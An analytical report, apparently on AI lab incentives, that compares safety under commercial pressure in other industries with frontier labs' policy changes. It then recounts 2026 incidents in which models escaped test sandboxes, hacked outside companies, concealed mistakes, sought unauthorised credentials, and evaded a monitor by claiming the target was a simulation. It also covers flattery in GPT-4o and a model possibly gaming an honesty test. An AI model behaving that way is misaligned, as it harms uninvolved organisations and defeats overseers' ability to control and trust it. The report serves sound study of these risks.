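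Dangerous businesses might borrow more, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower a firm's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The three events hit largely different firms, so a single hidden cause could not easily explain all the results. Their other evidence is more mixed. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries overall, but this pattern disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time.

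Injuries were also bad for shareholders, with firm value 6.1% lower for each standard-deviation increase in the injury rate. Cohn and Wardlaw conclude that a firm short of cash may turn down safety spending that would eventually have paid for itself. By the report's two tests, such a firm's managers have a reason to act safely but lack the means, so part of what looks like a bad incentive is a loss of competence. Pressure from lenders can have the same effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control.

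### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Until the late 1990s, American nuclear plants belonged mostly to utilities, and state regulators set the utilities' prices high enough to cover their costs. Over the next few years, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the safety records of the two groups of reactors before and after the sales. Safety improved at the reactors that were sold, and their output rose.

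In her 2013 thesis version of the study, Hausman estimated that the sales reduced unplanned power changes by 17%, fires by 46%, and serious enforcement actions by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by 35%. Such events are rare, so these estimates are imprecise, but she could rule out even moderate increases. She chose measures that are hard for operators to manipulate. An operator cannot hide an unplanned power change, for instance, because the grid meters the plant's output.

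Her explanation is that the new owners lost more money when a reactor stopped. Nuclear plants cost about 2.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, compared with 4.1 cents for steam plants burning fossil fuel, so an hour offline costs the owner a large profit. A regulated utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, but a company selling at market prices had to absorb it. Many of the faults that endanger the public also shut the plant down, so owners who wanted more revenue had reason to fix them.

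Hausman set out the limits of this argument in a 2014 article. The argument relies on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants, because otherwise an owner might keep a faulty reactor running. It may also fail at a plant that is about to close, where the owner has few future profits to protect and might skip repairs.

### Private equity in nursing homes and factories

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when these firms bought American nursing homes. Of about 12,400 for-profit homes operating between 2000 and 2017, private equity firms acquired 1,674. The researchers followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people,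 and counted deaths during the stay and in the 90 days after it.

Gupta and colleagues estimated that private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patient mortality by 11%. A simple comparison shows a rise of only about 2% after a buyout, but the homes had also started to admit healthier patients, who should have died less often. To correct for this, they used the fact that patients tend to choose a home close to where they live, so some went to a private equity home mainly because it was nearby and not because of their health. The effect varied widely between patients, and some may have benefited slightly.

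After private equity buyouts of nursing homes, nursing assistants, who provide most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and the homes' interest payments more than tripled. Market pressure did little to discourage this, because patients hardly respond to published quality ratings and the average home gets 75% of its revenue from the government. Quality fell mainly in homes that relied most on Medicare. *Care or Profit?* (Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 studies of private equity in nursing homes and found links to more hospital admissions and deaths, although some aspects of care had improved.

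The same type of owner seems to have made other workplaces safer. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of publicly traded companies that private equity firms had bought with similar workplaces elsewhere. Injuries per employee were 11.1% to 15.0% lower in the four years after a buyout than in the four years before it. The improvement was smaller when the buyout involved more debt, which fits Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result. It was larger at companies that many analysts had followed or whose big investors traded frequently. The researchers see this as a possible sign that escaping pressure for short-term results helped.

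The most likely reason for the difference is that owners lose more money when workers are injured than when patients die. An injured worker costs the owner money through compensation, lost production and sometimes fines. Cohn and colleagues also found that private equity firms were more likely to sell a company on the stock market, typically their most profitable way to sell, if its injury rate had fallen more. But when a patient dies two months after leaving a nursing home, the family may never suspect poor care, and the owner may lose nothing.

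### When pressure does harm

A frontier lab's incentives are like those of a nuclear plant's owner when its failures interrupt its revenue. If a model gives wrong answers or stops working, paying customers notice within days and can switch to a rival. The lab's incentives are more like those of a nursing home's owner when its failures hurt people who aren't its customers, especially if nobody can trace the harm to the model. Competition can therefore make a lab's products more reliable without making other people safer, and may even make them less safe.

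Wealth protects a lab from only some kinds of pressure. A lab with billions of dollars in reserve doesn't need to skip a test to save money, as a struggling airline might skip maintenance, but it may still skip the test to meet a launch date. A launch date can affect managers much as an analyst's forecast does, and the firms with the most injuries in Caskey and Ozel's study were meeting their targets. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources make a crowded race more dangerous.

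Inspections can partly make up for an owner's weak incentives to be safe. In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private owners and companies listed on the stock market. The mine safety agency sometimes closed or moved an inspection office, leaving some mines much farther from their inspectors. Mines with listed owners then increased their output per worker and committed more safety violations, while privately owned mines didn't change. Gilje and Wittry suggest that private owners often feel responsible for local workers, so they need less watching. Mayer and colleagues would call this sense of responsibility benevolence, which the incentives test leaves out.

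### Rare disasters

Most of the evidence above concerns injuries, fires and minor accidents, which happen often enough for researchers to count, but the greatest fear about AI is a rare catastrophe. The coal mine data provide the closest evidence on how commercial pressure affects unlikely but deadly risks, because inspectors rate each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Gilje and Wittry found that when a mine passed to a listed company, violations in the low-probability category rose by nearly 57%, but those in the highest-probability category didn't rise. Deaths increased by about four times the average rate for the whole sample. The exact size of that increase is uncertain because only 68 listed companies ever owned mines in the sample and deaths at any one mine are rare.

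Managers apparently took the risks that were least likely to have consequences for them. Coal output per hour rose by 13.2% after a mine became part of a listed company, and safety worsened most in the mines with the largest productivity gains. Safety worsened only in years when coal prices fell. Gilje and Wittry think that shareholders in those years could not tell bad luck from bad management, which gave managers a reason to raise output in any way that probably wouldn't cause an accident.

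Insurers and customers can learn little about how careful a lab is from ten major releases without a disaster. Suppose a careful lab runs a 1% risk of disaster with each release and a hasty one runs a 5% risk. After ten releases, the careful lab has about a 90% chance of having had no disaster, and the hasty lab has about a 60% chance. By contrast, airlines make millions of flights, so insurers and regulators can detect differences of a few accidents per million departures.

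Researchers often use minor events as a guide to major ones. Hausman could not measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with fires and unplanned power changes. That is plausible for a reactor, where one worn part can cause either a brief shutdown or a serious accident. The connection may be weaker in AI. A lab could halve the number of false statements its chatbot makes without making the model any less useful to someone building a weapon.

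Liability also works differently for rare disasters. An employer with frequent injuries has higher compensation costs every year, so its managers regularly see what poor safety costs. A lab that neglects a small risk of catastrophe pays nothing unless the catastrophe happens, and then the damage may exceed the lab's assets. By then the managers who took the risk may have left. Cohn and Wardlaw observed that even for ordinary companies, the rarity of serious accidents makes safety spending hard to justify to investors. A lab's managers would find it harder still, because they would be asking investors to accept a three-week delay to prevent something that has never happened.

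## What have AI labs done when safety and revenue pulled apart?

Since early 2025, frontier labs have faced several choices between safety and revenue in public. Sometimes they weakened a safety promise or released a model without the promised safety work. At other times they turned down revenue or delayed their own research.

Most of the promises are in the labs' safety frameworks. The major American AI companies told world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain and follow these frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical review for a watchdog called the Midas Project. But each lab writes its own framework and can revise it to remove a promise it would otherwise break.

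### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement must have adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability must also have them during development. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this statement, and The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

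The framework's clause is stricter than that sentence. OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and remains more protective than the rival.

OpenAI reasoned that a careless rival would raise the risk to the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. This is partly right. If a criminal can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing him. But suppose three labs have this clause and safeguards that rate 10 on some scale, and a fourth lab releases a dangerous model with safeguards that rate 2. Each of the three could drop to 3, close to the least careful lab's level, reasoning that its own drop added little to the risk, even if the three drops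 together added a lot.

OpenAI decides for itself whether the clause's conditions are met, but outsiders would hear about any use of the clause. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The clause's conditions do not apply to that judgement, and outsiders might not hear how rivals' behaviour affected it.

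### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model needed once its abilities passed a threshold. ASL-3, for example, was meant to stop people with basic scientific training from using a model to build a biological weapon, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

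Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026. The table compares version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026).

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Main promise** | A "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Plans for Anthropic, plus stricter recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
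| **Stopping work** | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two situations only |
| **Careless rivals** | In a footnote: "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay if a careless rival is close |

Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It also promises to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one of those competitors lacks strong safeguards. The models by Armstrong and by Bueno de Mesquita predict the most danger in this kind of close race.

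The two policies also treat uncertainty differently. Under the old one, if Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to treat the model as above it. Under the new one, Anthropic has to delay only if it has "clear evidence" of its lead or "strong evidence" about its competitors' safeguards. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

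Press accounts got the direction of the change right but left out some details. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* quoted the promise that depends on Anthropic's lead but omitted the one that depends on careful competitors. Gallagher wrote that Anthropic had dropped its core commitment to pause, which is true of the unconditional commitment. But that commitment had always been weaker than it sounded. It already had the footnote about careless rivals in 2025, and it let Anthropic resume training once it had secured a model against theft, even if its safeguards against misuse weren't ready. Anthropic had also met ASL-3 by then and had left the higher levels largely undefined, so most of the standards it gave up its promise to meet had not yet been written.

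Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a strong argument that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had come to favour competitiveness over safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

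Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to it. Still, a lab that must halt its most valuable project whenever it finds a danger has a strong reason not to find one, and replacing such a rule could lead the lab to test more honestly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

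Critics attributed this to commercial pressure. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He also blamed them for the race, because they had not pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. But Gallagher points out that it then wrote a separate, much less detailed document to comply with that law, so the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy never became legally binding. OpenAI also keeps a separate document for legal compliance, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

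In exchange for the weaker promise, Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must admit in these reports when a model poses a serious risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important details from the public version. Officials will therefore know more about the danger but will be able to hold Anthropic to fewer promises.

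### Missing reports and disputed rules

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it promised to keep publishing its safety findings "with each frontier model release". A day earlier it had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That was reasonable, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But a lab can define "frontier" for itself, so it can decide which releases such a promise covers.

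One of three later disputes that Gallagher describes concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Critics argued that under OpenAI's framework, this rating obliged the company to show that it had safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant the rule only for models that can also carry out long tasks without human direction, an ability it had no reliable way to measure.

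The framework partly supports OpenAI's reading, because the rule appears in a table of "potential" responses to exactly that ability. But under the rule, OpenAI will require a report on these safeguards if a model is High or Critical "in any of the Tracked Categories", which include cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Their reading is more natural, but no outside body could rule on the question before the release.

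Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under Google's framework, a "material increase in performance" calls for new safety evaluations. Google first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model still applied, then added that it had done further evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, which would mean the public used that model for a week before Google published its safety report.

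xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed the clearest breach. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, it published a full safety framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in just under the limit, at 49%. xAI may have made the model more honest to comply with the rule, or it may have trained the model to do just well enough on the test.

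### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained the failure in a post on 2 May. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery. Automated test results looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the model anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

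OpenAI's framework did not cover flattery, so the company broke no rule here. Commercial pressure may still have contributed, since people tend to return to a product they enjoy, and OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval than to its testers' doubts. Customers could also see the flattery, so OpenAI had a reason to fix it quickly, much as the owners of nuclear plants had a reason to fix faults that shut down a reactor.

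### Anthropic's refusals

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model called Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, some of which had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The company restricted access to the model instead of putting it on general sale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to take on an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper.

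Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction. Version 3.0 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The restriction is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic's managers make decisions than a delay required by the policy would have been. It also had advantages for Anthropic, because calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises how powerful it is, and restricting it avoids blame for crimes that people might otherwise have committed with it.

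The dispute with the Pentagon had a more obvious cost. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. According to Axios, the department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which may also have deterred other customers. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

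Here a government pressed Anthropic to relax a restriction. Encapsulated interest, in Hardin's sense, gave the company a reason to give way, because the customer it stood to lose wanted fewer limits. Anthropic did gain from refusing, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, but it could hardly have counted on that, and new app users may not make up for the loss of a major customer. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy during this dispute, so in the same few weeks it gave up one commitment because of its competitors and kept another at considerable cost.

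### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

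In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. OpenAI had also begun monitoring more of its models' activity, which added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitored. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either.

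OpenAI kept a promise by slowing Astra's development, and it did so before it was certain that the model was Critical. It confirmed that Astra was Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI was less prepared than it had expected to be. In 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but its August post still described changes to the framework as future work.

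OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down. Its agents had broken into other companies' systems, which could have led to lawsuits. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. A company that cared mainly about its reputation might announce its precautions and keep quiet about an incident nobody had noticed, but one undisclosed incident could also be an oversight.

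OpenAI paused training for a second time in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the first pause to July, after the Hugging Face attack. Condon reported that OpenAI announced the second pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause must have begun around 20 September. That was several days before the announcement, which suggests the pause was not a response to bad publicity. Radar Digital also reported that experimental models had exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, which let them reach outside services.

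The timing suggests that OpenAI stopped because of what it had found, not because of the headlines, although it may have known they were coming. President Trump was not pressing for a pause either, and told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that labs be required to produce a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

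The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That is long enough to finish a slow safety test but far too short to show whether a lab would let a competitor overtake it.

### The cryptography findings

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that unreleased models at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. Neither had promised in advance to handle such a discovery this way.

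The labs gave up scientific credit by withholding the details, at least for now, but probably lost little revenue. They also rely on secure networks themselves, and the announcement advertised what their models could do. The decision was responsible, but easier than turning away a customer or stopping a training run.

### The staff appeal of July 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. They wrote that no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the expected acceleration of AI progress to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

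The signatories work under this pressure themselves, and some of them took a risk by criticising the race their employers are in. But they were not defying management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped to shape the appeal's wording, and Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. The claim that nobody can slow down alone also suits a lab that doesn't want to slow down, because it shifts responsibility to governments.

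OpenAI's first pause is partial evidence against the claim, because OpenAI slowed down alone for two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic saw no need to do the same. The signatories could answer that a lab can pause briefly after an embarrassing accident without losing its place, but can't pause indefinitely. No frontier lab has yet stopped for long enough to test that.

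### Why motives are hard to infer

Economists treat a sacrifice as evidence of good character only if a less scrupulous company would lose more, or gain less, by making it. Many of the labs' sacrifices don't meet this condition, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have made them too. Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be principled or merely image-conscious. She expects that, after a hack that made headlines, a principled lab would be 90% likely to pause and an image-conscious one 70% likely. If the lab pauses, her confidence that it is principled should rise only from 50% to 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6).

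She would learn much more from a pause that the lab had no plan to announce. If a principled lab would pause in secret 60% of the time and an image-conscious one 10% of the time, discovering such a pause should raise her confidence that the lab is principled to 86% (0.6 ÷ 0.7). Unfortunately, outsiders are least likely to hear about sacrifices that labs make in secret.

When a lab weakens a safety rule, its motive is just as unclear. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had led to rushed work. That may well be true, since thorough tests twice a year could reveal more than rushed ones every quarter. But a company that simply found the deadline inconvenient would have made the same change and given the same explanation.

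The timing of a rule change can help show whether a lab was responding to commercial pressure or fixing a rule that didn't work, but often both explanations fit. In May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It replaced its whole safety policy two weeks later. The timing could suggest commercial pressure, because the rules changed just as they were about to become burdensome. But that is also when a lab first tries to apply its rules and discovers which ones don't work.

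### What evidence would settle it

The best evidence would be the labs' internal records. If Anthropic's staff proposed the 2026 rewrite because of ambiguous test results, before anyone knew which launches it would affect, the company was probably responding to what it had learned. If the proposal came after managers had worked out what a pause would cost, commercial pressure is the better explanation. Drafts would also show whether the company considered stricter rules that would have solved the same problem. Independent scientists could review the test results available at the time and say whether they themselves would have changed the rule.

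If a lab is learning, some of its changes should tighten its rules, even when this is expensive. OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026, but only after accidents that had embarrassed it. Anthropic's later amendments have also gone partly in this direction. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. It would be stronger evidence of learning if a lab tightened an expensive rule because of a test result that only its own staff had seen.

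Outsiders could also measure what the pauses cost OpenAI. Records of computing use would show whether its chips sat idle or moved to other profitable work, and release schedules from before and after would show whether any product was delayed. In two years, Congress may have lost interest and competitors may have cheaper systems. If OpenAI is still paying for its extra monitoring then, a wish for good publicity will be a poor explanation for the spending.

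In its new policy, Anthropic has promised to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead, or if its competitors are all careful and its own safeguards are weaker. How it applies that promise will be a test of whether commercial pressure drove the rewrite of the policy. If it did, Anthropic's managers will tend to conclude that neither condition has been met, even when outside experts think one has. Managers who meant what they wrote will at some point announce that Anthropic is ahead and delay a model.

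## Are AI labs competent to manage the risks they create?

During cybersecurity tests by their developers in 2026, models from at least four AI companies broke into real organisations' computer systems. Labs run these tests to learn how much a model could help a criminal, so the accidents happened during safety work. The companies had nothing to gain from the break-ins and risked lawsuits and embarrassment, but still failed to prevent them. The cases are therefore better evidence about the companies' competence than about their motives.

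### Tests that reached the real internet

In a typical test, a model has to break into a fictional company inside a sealed computing environment. The lab switches off the safeguards that restrict the public version of the model to find out what it can do without them. The sealed environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

Models could reach the internet in four of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's instructions wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and did not say which systems were off limits. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model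 broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it worked out that the target was real. An early version of an older model attacked outsiders after being unable to abort its task.

Anthropic noticed none of this at the time. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and within a day it had found three cases among 141,006 past test runs, the earliest from April. Two of the three victims had not noticed either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Staff found the fourth case, from January, only in August. They were collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered that the first search had missed some. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, that it had since searched about 481 million records and found no other case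 as serious.

Several ordinary checks were missing. Nobody confirmed before the tests began that the environment was sealed, and nobody watched the runs as they happened, although the longest lasted about 34 hours. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterwards. The first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them.

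Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. It had spent the spring strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it had overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside partners.

Other labs had similar accidents. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google confirmed its own cases in September, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the accidents to the supply chain for tests, and cites the outlet's earlier report of "three breaches, three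 labs, one vendor". If labs share a supplier, the same misunderstanding can occur at all of them, and each may assume somebody else has checked.

OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them, so they did not need an open connection. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In September the company disclosed six more incidents, the earliest almost a year old. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) describe models that concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, and passed messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

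### New controls

When outside partners test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards, Anthropic now requires them to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor every run. It has also built a monitor for its own tests that can block an action before the model carries it out.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers safeguards from training to release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A model needs a review before staff can use it and another before its release. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt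 a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if that system goes down.

How well the monitors work matters more than how quickly a job stops, because the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor triggers the shutdown. One of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for about seven months, and a fast off switch would not have helped during that time.

### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

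In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. The trade publication eSecurity Planet covered the dispute that followed in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the intruders had not reached model weights (the files needed to run a model), source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

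Both sides agree that outsiders got in, but they disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic had a reason to play the intrusion down, as did a start-up that sells security to exaggerate it. Even by Anthropic's account, customers' details leaked only months after a company-wide effort to tighten security. That effort had concentrated on systems holding model weights and customer data, and the intruders did not get the weights. As with the tests, the weak point was something another company had supplied.

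### What the labs' own tests miss

In July Anthropic described its first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, relying on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September it had revised that view, mainly because of Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software. When researchers reran that case from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

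Anthropic had found no sign of behaviour this severe in its pre-release checks. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates from simulations apply to real systems, but the behaviour was evidently easy to find once someone knew what to look for.

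The same problem affects monitoring. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's search of 481 million records also relied partly on Claude, which reviewed the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged. The search found all four known cases, which is some reassurance, but this can't show how many unknown cases a model with the same weakness would miss.

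A sudden rise in ability would be harder still to catch. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is reasonable because testers write questions with existing models in mind. A test may contain nothing hard enough to separate a slightly better model from a much better one, and testers may not think to test for an ability that no earlier model had.

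Even experts with inside access may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's August risk report covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. Readers cannot form their own view because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

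Tests before a public release can also come too late, because a lab's own staff use the model first. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". OpenAI has introduced a review before staff use in response to this kind of risk.

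### Independent grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades the safety work of nine AI companies and comes out twice a year. For the latest edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. The table gives the results overall and for three of the areas.

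| | Overall | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | F |
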